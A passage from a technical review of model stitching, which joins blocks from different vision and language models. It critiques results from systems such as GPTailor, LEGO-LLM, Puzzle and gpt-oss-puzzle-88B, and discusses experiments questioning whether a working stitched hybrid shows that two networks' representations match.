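Mai and colleagues also used their joins to save computation. Some systems that answer questions about images pass each picture through two or more vision models, because different models capture different information, and then give all the features to a language model. Running two models of the same size takes twice as much computation as running one. The VFM (vision foundation model) Stitch Tree runs the early blocks of one model, then splits into separate branches with the later blocks of each model. A stitching layer converts the shared features for the other model's branch.

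The test system combined CLIP and DINOv2 with a language model of 3 billion parameters. The system takes its visual features from block 23, so sharing the first 22 blocks adds only one block, or 1/23 = 4.3% more computation than running a single vision model. Sharing the first 14 adds nine, or 39%. These figures exclude the stitching layer. VQAv2 is a set of questions about photographs, and MME tests perception and reasoning.

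| | CLIP alone | Tree, 22 shared | Tree, 14 shared | Both models in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | 0% | 4.3% | 39% | 100% |
| VQAv2, yes/no | 91.75 | 92.12 | 92.54 | 92.72 |
| VQAv2, number | 58.74 | 59.21 | 60.69 | 61.64 |
| VQAv2, other | 69.00 | 69.15 | 69.88 | 70.30 |
| MME, perception | 1,418.5 | 1,451.6 | 1,474.4 | 1,460.3 |
| MME, cognition | 277.1 | 305.7 | 301.8 | 311.8 |

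For each score, Mai and colleagues calculated the share of the two-model gain that the tree recovered:

(tree − CLIP alone) / (both models − CLIP alone).

Sharing 22 blocks recovered an average of 45% of the gain across the five scores, and sharing 14 recovered 84%. With 22 shared blocks, the results ranged from 11.5% on the "other" questions in VQAv2 to 82.5% on MME cognition, and were less than 40% on every type of VQAv2 question. Sharing 14 blocks was more dependable, recovering at least two thirds of the gain on every score.

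Mai and colleagues also overstate the saving for a system with four vision models. They say that a tree with 14 shared blocks reduces memory and computation by 54%. By their own count, the tree uses 217% as much as a single model, compared with 400% for running all four. The tree therefore uses 54% of what the four models use, a saving of 46%.

The tree is evidence that a stitching layer can work for more than one narrow task. Mai and colleagues trained the layer for one epoch on the same general collection of captions and conversations used to train the language model, then used the same layer for both benchmarks. Those conversations include questions like those in VQAv2, so the MME results are better evidence of generality. The experiment lacks a self-stitch control, however. A second branch made from CLIP's own last block would show how much of the gain comes from DINOv2 and how much from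 an extra trained layer. The fMoW results also suggest that the choice of model for the shared blocks matters, since CLIP was a good target at block 22 but a poor source.

### Different architectures and distant layers

All of these joins connect vision transformers of equal depth, at the same depth in each. Neil Traft (2026) dropped both conditions in *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*. One hybrid feeds the early layers of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, into the later layers of Swin-Tiny, a transformer. Its ImageNet accuracy was close to that of the original models, though the borrowed weights were unchanged. Similar hybrids from DeRy and SN-Net had relied on full tuning, which could have repaired a poor match. Traft's result shows that the adapter alone can make that repair.

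The adapter must make large changes when the layers it joins are far apart. For a standard 224-pixel image, the first stage of ResNet-50 outputs a grid of 56 by 56, while the last stage of Swin-Tiny works on 7 by 7. Traft resizes the grid by interpolation, which calculates each value in the new grid from nearby values in the old one. Going from 3,136 positions to 49 loses detail unless the features already summarize it. The adapter then converts the features with a nonlinear transformation.

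Larger adapters take more compute to run, so Traft also proposes bottleneck adapters, which compress the features into a shorter vector and then expand them again. A single matrix that maps 1,024 features to 1,024 has about 1.05 million weights. Two matrices that go through a 128-feature vector have about 262,000 weights in total, a quarter as many, but they can pass on at most 128 independent combinations of the original features.

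Traft wanted to find out how far stitching can go, and for that purpose any adapter that works is a success. But joins between the most distant layers are the hardest to interpret as evidence of compatibility. A hybrid that goes from a very early layer to a very late one skips most of the processing that either original network would have done, so the adapter has to do whatever part of it the task requires. Balogh and Jelasity had already found that even a linear layer trained on the task can make very distant layers look highly similar, and a nonlinear one has more freedom to do so.

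The ResNet-50 and Swin-Tiny hybrid also provides less evidence about differences in training than Mai and colleagues' experiments do. Both networks are usually trained on ImageNet classification, so they would be expected to keep similar information about each picture despite their different designs.

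## Blocks that share an origin or were trained to fit

Nearly every working join described so far has needed at least a fitted matrix between the two networks, because separate training runs leave features in different orders and orientations. Engineers can avoid most of this problem by taking blocks from networks that started from the same weights, or by training blocks from the start to work with the same adjacent component. Neither approach tests whether unrelated networks are compatible, but both show how much easier it is to join blocks that already are.

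### GPTailor: layers from fine-tuned versions of one model

*GPTailor* (Su, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shortens a language model by deleting some of its layers and replacing some of the others with layers from its fine-tuned versions. For Llama 2 7B, these versions were Llama-2-7B-Chat, MAmmoTH-7B (tuned for mathematics) and Llama-2-Coder-7B. All three began as copies of Llama 2 7B, so their features should still largely line up.

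Every layer keeps its place in the order. At each position, the search can delete the layer, take it from any one of the four models, or merge several versions into one. Merging works on the weights themselves. If θ₀ holds the original layer's weights and θ_t holds those of fine-tuned version t, the merged layer has the weights

θ₀ + λ Σ (θ_t − θ₀),

summed over the chosen versions. It adds up the changes that fine-tuning made and scales them by λ. This only makes sense for models with a shared origin, whose units still correspond.

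There are about 28 million ways to delete nine of the 32 layers. Each of the 23 remaining positions has eight options: the original layer, or any combination of the three fine-tuned versions. That gives roughly 10²⁸ possible hybrids, before any choice of λ. Su and colleagues tested 500, using a statistical model of the results so far to choose each new hybrid. The tests measured accuracy on questions from four benchmarks. To limit the time spent on poor candidates, 41% of the tests used only 100 questions from each benchmark.

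GPTailor uses no stitching layer and no retraining. Its only correction is to scale each layer's output by a single number, which the search also chooses. In the best 13B hybrid, that number is exactly 1 for 28 of the 30 remaining layers. This hybrid also skips nine consecutive layers, so the output of the 25th goes straight into the 35th.

The table gives average scores over 14 tests. The intact model is the best of the four that supplied layers. ShortGPT is an earlier method that deletes the layers that change their input least.

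| | Layers deleted | Intact model | GPTailor | Share kept | Share kept by ShortGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 10 of 40 | 55.9 | 54.3 | 97.3% | 90.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9 of 32 | 52.6 | 48.6 | 92.2% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9 of 32 | 63.6 | 53.8 | 84.5% | 62.8% |

These are good results for models with no retraining, but the percentages make the losses look smaller than they are. Most of the tests are multiple-choice, so a model can score points by guessing. One search, guided by how well the hybrid predicted Wikipedia text, produced a 7B model that did no better than guessing on most tests. It still averaged 25.4, which is 48% of the intact model's performance by the table's measure. If we count 25.4 as zero, the good 7B hybrid kept about 85%. The hybrids lost more on writing than on answering questions. On XSum, which asks for a one-sentence summary of an article, the 7B score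 fell from 22.5 to 13.0, and the Llama 3 score fell from 18.0 to 3.0.

Having other versions of the model to draw on accounts for 3.7 points of GPTailor's 6.1-point lead over ShortGPT. The remaining 2.4 points come from searching for the right layers to delete. When the search could only delete layers from a single 7B model, its best result was 44.8, compared with ShortGPT's best of 42.4.

The search did slightly worse, at 43.2, when it could choose layers from different versions but not merge them. Su and colleagues conclude that combining layers without merging is suboptimal, but noise in the search could explain a gap of this size. The search could still take every layer from one model, so a perfect search would have done at least as well, by its own criteria, as one limited to that model. With eight layers deleted, the actual search found a 7B hybrid that averaged 47.1, below the 48.6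 it found with nine deleted. The mixed hybrid would also have been ahead without two of the 14 tests.

The search that deleted no layers is more useful for judging compatibility. It combined the four 7B models into one that averaged 54.3, higher than any of them alone. Layers from models with a common ancestor can evidently be placed next to each other without an adapter and with little or no loss in performance. By contrast, about half of StitchLLM's joins from Llama 2 13B to Llama 2 7B failed its filter even with a trained matrix.

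### Blocks from less closely related models

*AssyLLM* (Zhan, Li and Xu, 2025) also assembles language models from borrowed blocks, but most of its blocks have no common ancestor. It is designed for federated fine-tuning, in which many small devices adapt a model together without sharing their data. Its blocks come from Llama-7B, Vicuna-7B, OPT-6.7B, BERT-base and RoBERTa-large. Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama, while the other three were each trained from scratch and differ in design. The devices choose blocks using a score that combines CKA with a KL divergence between activations.

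Zhan and colleagues needed a trained adapter to connect these blocks. It projects the activations to the right width and then applies cross-attention, in which one set of vectors is updated with information from another. They report accuracy up to 18.26% higher than traditional methods of fine-tuning on devices with little memory, but this comparison does not show how much of an intact model's ability the hybrids keep.

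*Building LLMs Like LEGO* (Wu, Zhou and Tan, 2026) reports a result that seems to make shared origin less important. Its system, LEGO-LLM, joined frozen blocks from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Open-LLaMA-7B, which a separate team trained from scratch. It puts a small perceptron, called a glue layer, between blocks. To train the glue layers, the system feeds the blocks random vectors instead of text. Each glue layer learns to turn one block's output into the input the next block would have received in its own network.

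On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the hybrid averaged 42.8% over six languages, against 41.1% and 41.0% for the intact models. This is weak evidence that independent models can be combined without losing accuracy, because the intact models scored only about eight points above the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, which left little room for a drop. The hybrid's gain is also smaller than its reported standard deviation of 3.0 points.

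I am also cautious about this result because the hybrid in several places merges the weights of a LLaMA-2 layer with those of an Open-LLaMA layer, sometimes from a very different depth. Averaging weights whose units correspond to unrelated features ought to do serious damage. Perhaps the search put these layers where they matter little, or the test is too easy to pass. The hybrid scores 55% in English, so it works to some degree, but we would learn more from a harder benchmark.

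Wu and colleagues also combined six models fine-tuned for different languages, apparently from one base. Accuracy on XNLI was 51.6% with the glue layers and 40.9% without them, although models with a shared origin should hardly need such layers. The glue layers probably helped because LEGO-LLM can move blocks to new depths, while GPTailor keeps every layer at its original depth. Fine-tuned versions of one model have similar features at the same depth, but layer 24 of one may still be a poor substitute for layer 4 of another.

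### Modules trained around a shared model

Blocks trained from separate random initializations can also fit together if something constrains their features during training. *Deep Incubation* (2022) describes a way to do this for networks that are too large to train easily as a whole.

Suppose the target network has 12 layers, which an engineer divides into three modules of four. The engineer first trains a tiny three-layer network, called the meta model, in the ordinary way, with one layer for each module. To train the second module, the engineer puts it in place of the meta model's second layer and trains the resulting network to classify images, keeping the other two meta layers frozen. The engineer trains the first and third modules the same way, each in its own copy of the meta model. Finally, the engineer discards the meta layers and connects the three modules.

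This final step connects the modules for the first time. The first module has learned to produce features that the meta model's second layer can use. It does not have to reproduce the output of the layer it replaced, but the frozen layer after it applies fixed weights to each feature, which strongly limits how the module can order or rotate its output. The second module has learned to use features in the order that the meta model's first layer supplies them. The two modules therefore share a convention for arranging features.

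If each module instead trained inside its own separately initialized network, the order of its features would again be arbitrary, and connecting the modules directly should fail as Lenc and Vedaldi's uncorrected join did. The engineer avoids this by first training one very small network, the meta model, which sets the order of features for every module.

### Learngene Pool: blocks distilled from one ancestor

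In Learngene Pool, Shi and colleagues give blocks a common convention by distilling one large trained network, DeiT-B (the "ancestor"), into several smaller "auxiliary" models with fewer or narrower blocks. Where an auxiliary model's width differs from DeiT-B's, trainable matrices convert its activations so that they can be compared with DeiT-B's during distillation. The auxiliary models' blocks then form a pool from which an engineer can stitch networks of many sizes.

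These matrices should also make the blocks easy to join. If a narrow block's converted output resembles DeiT-B's activations at some depth, and a wide block has learned to work with activations like those, then the conversion matrix is already close to a usable stitching layer. SN-Net, by contrast, has to fit its matrices between anchors that nobody trained to match in this way.

Shi and colleagues compare the two systems at equal storage:

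| Parameters | SN-Net | Learngene Pool |
|---|---|---|
| 44.04 million | 67.89% | 75.05% |
| 65.03 million | 69.11% | 77.42% |

The leads of seven and eight points probably have little to do with better joins. A complete network of six blocks with 768 features has 44.04 million parameters, so the first row appears to compare two networks that contain no join. SN-Net's 69.11% in the second row likewise matches the score of its intact nine-block anchor. SN-Net's best hybrids in the same experiments beat these anchors with fewer parameters, and using them for the comparison would reduce the leads to about four and five points.

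The ancestor is both a very good teacher and a common reference, so this comparison cannot show how much each role helps the blocks join. Shi and colleagues could have tested this by distilling each auxiliary model from a different, equally accurate ancestor. If the blocks then joined just as well, the benefit would come from good training rather than a shared ancestor.

### Puzzle: replacements for a parent's blocks

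*Puzzle*, which NVIDIA researchers presented at the ICML conference in 2025, applies a stricter version of this idea to much larger models. It starts from one trained language model, the parent. For every layer, it builds a library of alternatives that need less computation. One alternative to an attention step might have the heads share keys and values, another might replace attention with a linear layer, and a third might remove it altogether.

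Each alternative trains separately to imitate the part of the parent that it might replace. It receives the activations that enter that part and learns to reproduce the activations that come out. If B is the original and B′ the alternative, training aims for

B′(x) ≈ B(x)

for the activations x that B normally receives. This is close to the strict equivalence that Yang and colleagues had to give up for DeRy. Puzzle can use it because all the alternatives for a layer have the same original to copy. They need no stitching layer, and they can train in parallel, since each one needs only the parent's activations.

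The next step chooses one alternative for each layer. Puzzle puts a single alternative into the otherwise intact parent, measures how well the model still works, and repeats this for every alternative. If qᵢ(k) is the resulting score for alternative k in layer i, and cᵢ(k) is its running cost, the method chooses k₁, k₂ and so on to

maximize Σ qᵢ(kᵢ) subject to Σ cᵢ(kᵢ) ≤ C.

Puzzle's choice of blocks can be subject to several limits, such as memory and speed limits. Choosing blocks under these limits is an integer program, like the one in DeRy, but Puzzle can actually solve it. DeRy has no intact parent in which to test a block, and a block's value depends on the blocks around it, which may come from other networks. DeRy therefore ranks whole hybrids with NASWOT, which needs no labels. Puzzle's scores come from working models, so they are much better evidence that a block fits.

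Adding up the scores assumes that the damage from several replacements is roughly the sum of the damage from each. This can fail if, for example, two layers do similar work and the model can lose either one but not both. Puzzle therefore ends by training the whole assembled model to imitate the parent.

### Shrinking gpt-oss-120B

*Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a recent Puzzle model. The parent was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

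The alternatives here were reduced versions of the parent's own layers, so they did not have to learn to imitate them. An expert layer could keep 8, 16, 32, 64, 96 or all 128 of its experts. Bercovich and colleagues decided which to keep by removing one expert at a time and measuring the average squared change in the layer's output. Half of the model's 36 attention layers attend to the whole preceding text, and each of those could switch to a window of the latest 8,192 tokens.

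These options allow about 10³³ different models, but scoring them one replacement at a time takes only 198 tests. Bercovich and colleagues scored the expert layers by how much the model's final activations changed. They found this unsuitable for attention layers because predicting the next token usually depends on nearby text, so a model could lose its ability to use text from much earlier while its activations barely changed. They scored those layers with a benchmark of reasoning over long documents. Similar activations therefore did not reliably show that a model had kept its important abilities, even when it was compared with a slightly altered copy of itself.

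The chosen model, gpt-oss-puzzle-88B, drops a quarter of the parent's experts and limits attention to a window in eight of the 18 attention layers that had covered the whole text. On a server with eight H100 GPUs, it produces tokens 1.63 times as fast as the parent with long texts and 1.22 times as fast with short ones.

The model needed more training to reach its final accuracy. Bercovich and colleagues trained it on 84 billion tokens to imitate the parent's answers, partly so that its blocks would work better together, and then used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. They made two versions with different training data and averaged their weights, which was possible because both had started from the same model.

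The result scored between 100.8% and 108.2% of the parent's average, depending on how much reasoning the user asked for. These scores don't measure how well the blocks fit, because the parent did not receive the same reinforcement learning. Better evidence of fit is that the experts and routers stayed frozen throughout. The experts hold most of the model's parameters, so most of the borrowed weights worked in the new model without change. Still, 84 billion tokens is a lot of repair for blocks that came from a single model and kept their original positions.

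### What has reached released models

Puzzle has produced several models that anyone can download. The first paper reports two, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-51B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-Nemotron-49B, both made from 70-billion-parameter Llama models. They run 2.17 times as fast as their parent models, fit on one H100 and keep 98.4% of the benchmark accuracy. NVIDIA has also released gpt-oss-puzzle-88B and, according to gmagazine, Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B, a version of Nemotron-3-Super cut from 120.7 billion parameters to 75.3 billion with the same 88-block layout.

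All four models take their blocks from a parent model or from replacements made to match it. This fits the suspicion that recombining blocks becomes practical for products mainly when the blocks already match. But four models from one company are not enough to establish this, because someone may have released a model built from unrelated blocks.

NVIDIA's aim, rather than compatibility, could also explain the pattern. A company that wants a faster gpt-oss-120B has little reason to look for blocks elsewhere, even if they would fit. Unrelated blocks would be more attractive to someone combining the abilities of two models, which Puzzle does not attempt. Puzzle either keeps each block in its original position or replaces it with a more efficient version, so its success is better evidence of how much of a trained model is dispensable than of whether different models can exchange parts.

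## What the cases have in common and what a working hybrid proves

Engineers have joined blocks from models as closely related as two fine-tuned copies of one original and as different as a transformer and a recurrent network. The cases below run roughly from most to least closely related.

| Case | What the networks shared | Trained after the join | Stitching layer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
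| GPTailor, Su and colleagues | One ancestor | Nothing | None, only a scale factor | Kept 84% to 97% of the benchmark average |
| gpt-oss-puzzle-88B, Bercovich and colleagues | One parent | Everything except experts and routers | None | Faster than the parent and about as accurate |
| BlockLLM, Hu and colleagues | One ancestor or one family | Stitching layer | One linear layer for all depths | Fewer duplicate weights to store, weak test of compatibility |
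| SN-Net, Pan and colleagues | Family and data | All weights | One matrix | Smooth range of sizes, but mixed results when frozen |
| SN-Netv2, Pan and colleagues | Family and data | All weights | Fixed matrix with a low-rank correction | Good on segmentation, weaker on object detection |
| ESTA, He and colleagues | Family and data | Low-rank corrections and biases | Matrix with a low-rank correction | Better than SN-Net on small datasets |
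| StitchLLM within a family, Hu and colleagues | Tokenizer, usually developer | Stitching layer | One matrix | Good at late large-to-small joins |
| DeRy, Yang and colleagues | Mostly ImageNet training | Stitching layers and classifier, or all weights | One matrix per join | Frozen hybrids kept 54% to 95% of tuned accuracy |
| StitchNet, Teerapittayanon and colleagues | ImageNet training | Nothing | Matrix calculated from 32 images | Some hybrids beat their parents on a two-class task |
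| ResNet-50 to Swin-Tiny, Traft | Usually ImageNet training | Adapter | Nonlinear, with a resized grid | Close to the original models |
| Pythia to RWKV, *NinaXander* | Tokenizer and training text | Adapter | Linear in one hybrid | Fair on science questions, poor at predicting text |
| StitchLLM, Llama 2 to Llama 3, Hu and colleagues | Developer | Stitching layer | One matrix | Much worse than within a family |
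| Vision foundation models, Mai and colleagues | Design and patch grid | Stitching layer and classifier | Perceptron or one matrix | Usually as good as the intact target |

### Depth, shared positions and retraining

Nearly all of these systems keep each block at about the relative depth it had in its original network. This is weak evidence that blocks need to stay at that depth, because the engineers usually adopted the rule before they tested alternatives. When people did break it, the result depended on the stitching layer. Yang and colleagues put blocks from the wrong stage into ResNet-50 after a single matrix, and the blocks did badly, but Traft's nonlinear adapters could join very distant layers. Depth therefore probably matters most when the adapter is weak.

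A common ancestor seems to help, but hybrids can work without one. The hybrids that needed the least repair came from networks with a common ancestor, and joining two generations of Llama produced one of the clearest failures. But in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, DINOv2 and SigLIP2 worked well together although they had learned from different images with different objectives.

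One thing those two models do share is how they divide up a picture, and there is a mechanical reason why this matters. The usual stitching layer works on one position at a time. If z_p is the source's activation vector at position p, the target receives

M z_p + c

at the same position, where M is the matrix and c holds the biases. Nothing in this formula can move information between positions, so position p has to stand for the same part of the input in both networks. DINOv2 and SigLIP2 use patches of different sizes but the same 24-by-24 grid, so they meet this condition. Llama 2 and Llama 3 often don't, because their tokenizers cut sentences in different places. Models of one family usually share a tokenizer, which may be much of the reason why StitchLLM's rule about staying within a family works.

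But matching positions are not enough. About half of StitchLLM's large-to-small joins between Llama 2 13B and 7B failed its accuracy filter, even though those two models share a tokenizer.

It is harder to tell how much retraining a join needs, because engineers who want accuracy tune whatever they can. The best comparison is between DeRy's frozen and tuned versions of the same hybrids, which differed by 4 to 36 points. Retraining also repairs damage unrelated to mismatched features. Bercovich and colleagues trained gpt-oss-puzzle-88B on 84 billion tokens although all its blocks came from one parent, probably in large part because they had removed a quarter of its experts.

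### Whether the larger model should come first

Pan and colleagues let a small model feed a larger one and tune every weight. Hu and colleagues let a large model feed a smaller one and keep the blocks frozen. In the frozen vision hybrids, CLIP was a poor source at late joins but a good target. A possible explanation for much of this is that a network, as it processes an input, discards details its own later blocks don't need, and nothing after the join can recover them.

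Information theory has a precise version of this, the data processing inequality. Let X be the input, Z the source's activations at the cut, and Y the correct answer. Any output f(Z) that a network computes from Z alone satisfies

I(Y; f(Z)) ≤ I(Y; Z),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality holds whether f is a frozen network or a retrained one. The explanation that frozen later layers cannot restore what the source discarded is therefore slightly misleading, since retrained later layers can't restore it either. Full tuning helps because it also changes the source, whose blocks can learn to keep what the new back half needs.

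The Llama experiments fit this account. ESTA put LLaMA-7B in front of LLaMA-13B and tuned low-rank corrections throughout the hybrid, which then answered questions coherently. StitchLLM froze the front part of its small-to-large hybrids, and they did badly. The two papers used different models and tests, so the comparison is loose. CLIP's decline as a source between blocks 14 and 18 also fits the account.

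But discarded information cannot explain how badly StitchLLM's small-to-large hybrids did. Hu and colleagues describe a small front as an "irreversible bottleneck" that limits the hybrid to the small model's level, but on MMLU these hybrids scored below the small model. The small model's own last blocks got a better score from the same activations, so the necessary information must still have been there. The larger model's blocks should even have had an advantage, since they can add knowledge stored in their own weights, such as a fact that answers the question. They seem to have been unable to use the activations they received.

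The widths of the models may be part of the reason. A matrix from Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.1 8B turns 2,048 numbers into 4,096, so its outputs can vary in at most 2,048 of the larger model's 4,096 dimensions. A frozen target has never received activations restricted in this way, while a tuned one can adapt to them. In the other direction, the matrix produces 2,048 features from 4,096, which is an easier regression problem. Width can't be the whole explanation either, because some of SN-Net's small-to-large hybrids worked with a calculated matrix and frozen blocks despite a similar restriction, and CLIP has the same width as the models it was joined to.

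If tuning lets a small source keep more information, that would explain why small-to-large joins become acceptable, but not why SN-Net prefers them to large-to-small joins. Pan and colleagues suggest that squeezing a wide vector into a narrow one makes training harder. Their later system, SN-Netv2, used both directions and benefited from doing so. Before any training, its better hybrids were usually those that switched models early, whichever model came first. SN-Net's rule therefore seems to be a way to keep one training procedure stable, and it doesn't really contradict StitchLLM's rule.

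Someone could test these explanations by joining one pair of models in both directions and tuning only the front, only the back, or neither. If discarded information is the main obstacle in a small-to-large hybrid, tuning the front should help much more than tuning the back. If the back can't use the activations it receives, tuning the back alone should raise the hybrid to at least the small model's level. None of the three papers reports this comparison. For now, an engineer who must keep the blocks frozen has good reason to put the stronger model in front.

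### Joining networks that learned unrelated tasks

All of this assumes that a working frozen hybrid is evidence of matching representations. Smith, Mannering and Marcu challenged that assumption in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* by joining networks that could not have learned the same things.

Their simplest experiments use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They gave each digit class its own background color, so a network could classify these fully correlated images by either shape or color. They trained one ResNet-18 on digits with random background colors, which forced it to use shape, and another on the same kind of images with the color as the label. Both networks classified more than 98% of the fully correlated images correctly. The stitching layer was a 1×1 convolution with batch normalization, a rescaling step, on either side. At all five depths they tried, the hybrid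 with the color network in front and the shape network behind was more accurate on the correlated images than the intact shape network.

The color network might have passed information about shape through its layers even though it didn't need it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a network on plain colored squares and joined it to a network trained on gray digits. They also trained and tested the stitching layer on colored squares, so this data contained no digits. The hybrid told the ten colors apart with 100% accuracy at every join, while the intact digit network scored 99.0% on digits.

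They then replaced the source with random numbers. For each of ten classes, they drew one random vector and made 6,000 samples by adding noise to it. A network trained on digits could classify these samples once a stitching layer had converted them.

It isn't hard to see why this works. Suppose there are K classes, and μ_k is the center of the cluster for class k. Let t_k be any activation vector that the target's last blocks assign to class k. If the centers are linearly independent, there is always a matrix M with

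M μ_k = t_k for every k.

A sample μ_k + ε then becomes t_k + Mε, and the target gives the right answer as long as the noise term Mε is small. The matrix only needs to send each class to one suitable point, and it doesn't matter why the samples are clustered. Smith and colleagues checked this explanation by adding more noise, and accuracy fell as the clusters began to overlap.

Another experiment shows how freely a matrix can redirect clusters. They cut a digit network, joined it back to itself and trained the stitching layer with every label shifted by one, so that a 7 was labeled an 8. This also worked, especially at later joins, although the features of a 7 and an 8 must differ for the original network to tell them apart.

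The harder experiments use ResNet-50. In the table, "Stylized" is a network trained on a version of ImageNet with altered textures. Ordinary ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture, and this training pushes the network to rely on shape instead. The birdsong network recognizes ten species from spectrograms, or pictures of sound. Each hybrid classifies the kind of data its source was made for.

| Source → target | Join 1 | Join 2 | Join 3 | Join 4 | Join 5 | Before the classifier | Intact target |
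|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.4% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.6% | 11.2% | 17.6% | 30.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet (ten classes) → birdsong | 15.4% | 19.0% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.8% | 4.1% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |

The last join in each row proves very little. Only the final linear classifier W comes after it, so the stitching layer M and the classifier together compute a linear map, WM. If the rows of W are linearly independent, M can make WM equal any matrix of that shape, so training the stitching layer there amounts to training a new classifier on the source's features. In ordinary accuracy, the birdsong hybrid beats its baseline only at this join, although it comes close one join earlier.

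The birdsong results from the middle of the network support stitching as a test of compatibility. Joins 3 and 4 reached only 25.0% and 46.2%, far below the baseline of 78.0%, which is the kind of result the test should give for two unrelated networks. Smith and colleagues trained for just 20 epochs and did not adjust the settings, so better training might have raised these scores. The noise is a more serious problem for the test, since it passed from join 3 onward. But noise in perfectly separate clusters is much easier to convert than the middle activations of a real network, because at that point the network has usually not yet sorted its inputs into classes.

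Smith and colleagues conclude that stitching cannot show whether two networks capture similar information. Their evidence is convincing for late joins on tasks with a few well-separated classes. Their argument has a gap in other cases, because the experiments that exclude leaked information also give the target a task it was never trained on, which Bansal and colleagues' original test did not allow. Bansal and colleagues' results with random fronts had already shown that joins close to the input are weak evidence, so the most informative joins should be in the middle, after the source has done substantial processing but before it has determined the class.

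### Right answers from unnatural activations

Balogh and Jelasity examined what a trained stitching layer sends to the target. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they initialized every stitching layer with a least-squares match, then trained some of them on the labels for 30 epochs.

Within one ResNet-18, this training let 47 of the 64 possible pairs of blocks be joined while keeping at least 95% of the intact network's accuracy. The activations after block 8, the last, could even be fed back in after block 1 and pass through blocks 2 to 8 again with no loss of accuracy. Features at those two depths should be very different, but by block 8 the network has largely sorted the images into ten classes, and a matrix can redirect ten clusters much as it did with Smith and colleagues' noise. The reverse join, from block 1 to the position after block 8, kept only 40% of the accuracy because it skips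 nearly all the processing.

Balogh and Jelasity used their detectors to measure how unusual the converted activations were. Each detector is a whole network that first learns to classify CIFAR-10 images from the activations at one layer. If its class scores are s_1 to s_10, it computes the energy

E = −log Σ exp(s_j).

Further training makes the detector give low energy to activations from CIFAR-10 images and high energy to activations from unrelated images. It can then compare the target's own activations with the converted ones. The score is 0.5 if the two sets have indistinguishable energies and 1 if the converted activations always have higher energy. For the ResNet-18, the score was at least 0.90 for 37 of the 64 pairs and 1.00 for the join from block 8 back to block 1.

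A powerful detector might flag a small difference that has no effect on the target, but these detectors generally classified a hybrid's activations as normal when a least-squares match gave it high accuracy. The unusual activations therefore came mostly from training on the labels.

Balogh and Jelasity also checked two simpler explanations in their supplement. A ResNet whose layers all had the same grid size gave the same pattern, so resizing the grid was not the cause. A small transformer trained on ImageNet behaved similarly after only five epochs of training the stitching layers, so a task with 1,000 classes is evidently not enough, by itself, to prevent distant layers from looking compatible.

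Full tuning gives a hybrid even more ways to reach the right answer. An engineer whose hybrid works need not worry about this, but it may make the hybrid less reliable outside its training data.

### Better evidence that representations match

There are good replies to these objections, and some of the systems already provide part of the evidence.

On a harder task, a matrix is less likely to succeed by only redirecting a few clusters. StitchNet is the most open to this explanation, because its best-known result only separates cats from dogs. DeRy and SN-Net use the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and StitchLLM trains its layers to predict one of at least 32,000 tokens. The vision foundation models are even stronger evidence against it. Nobody had trained DINOv2 or SigLIP2 to recognize the 62 kinds of land use in fMoW, and a linear classifier on their final features got only about half the images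 right. Their activations do not form clean clusters for those classes, so cluster matching is an unlikely explanation for hybrids that do as well as the intact models.

It also helps to train the stitching layer without labels, by matching the target's features. StitchNet does this with least squares, as does SN-Net before its joint training, while Mai and colleagues match the final features. Balogh and Jelasity have a good argument for matching at the join. They damaged layers by reducing the rank of their activations, then measured how much accuracy a linear classifier on those activations lost. The accuracy of least-squares hybrids tracked this loss well, with average rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.92 in six settings, compared with 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA.

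Least squares is an unreliable measure for transformers, though. When Balogh and Jelasity used the accuracy of least-squares hybrids to match corresponding layers of separately trained networks, they got 66% right for ResNets but only 12% for the small transformers, barely better than guessing. Hybrids trained on the labels did worse, at 35% and 10%.

Matching features doesn't completely close the loophole either. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 pictures with an added pixel pattern whose color gave away the class. The network relied almost entirely on that color and did little better than guessing on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. They then joined it to a normal CIFAR-10 network and tested the hybrid on pictures with the added pixels. When the networks were joined at a late layer,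 the hybrid's predictions agreed closely with the normal network's, even when the stitching layer had learned only to match features.

Athanasiadis and colleagues solve this by testing what information the source discards as well as what it keeps. For each training image x, they start from random noise and adjust it into an image x′ for which the source's front produces almost the same activations as for x. Another network may still respond to x′ as it would to noise. They then train the stitching layer on x′ to reproduce the target's response to x′, and test the hybrid on ordinary images. The layer learns the right conversion if the target also responds similarly to x and x′, but if the target relies on different features, its response to x′ is a misleading goal.

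With this change, the accuracy of the network trained on pixel patterns quickly fell to chance, while normal networks from different random starts lost much less accuracy. The same procedure also largely prevented stitching layers from using color cues that were absent from both networks' training data. Athanasiadis and colleagues repeated the main results with other architectures, including vision transformers, but tested only image classifiers.

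This test is stricter than an engineer needs. Two networks could match on every real photograph and still differ on artificial images like x′. Their hybrid would then be usable, even though the networks would not represent the world in quite the same way. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent measure of true similarity to judge their method against.

A different kind of check measures how much the stitching layer learns by itself. Mai and colleagues did this with self-stitch controls, and at late joins their hybrids did only slightly better than the controls. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes stitching from a randomly initialized network to measure the same unwanted learning. Bansal and colleagues had used a random source in 2021, but this easy control seems to be missing from the later engineering work. But neither control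 would expose the cluster problem. A random network doesn't sort images into classes, so it would fail at a late join where Smith and colleagues' noise succeeded.

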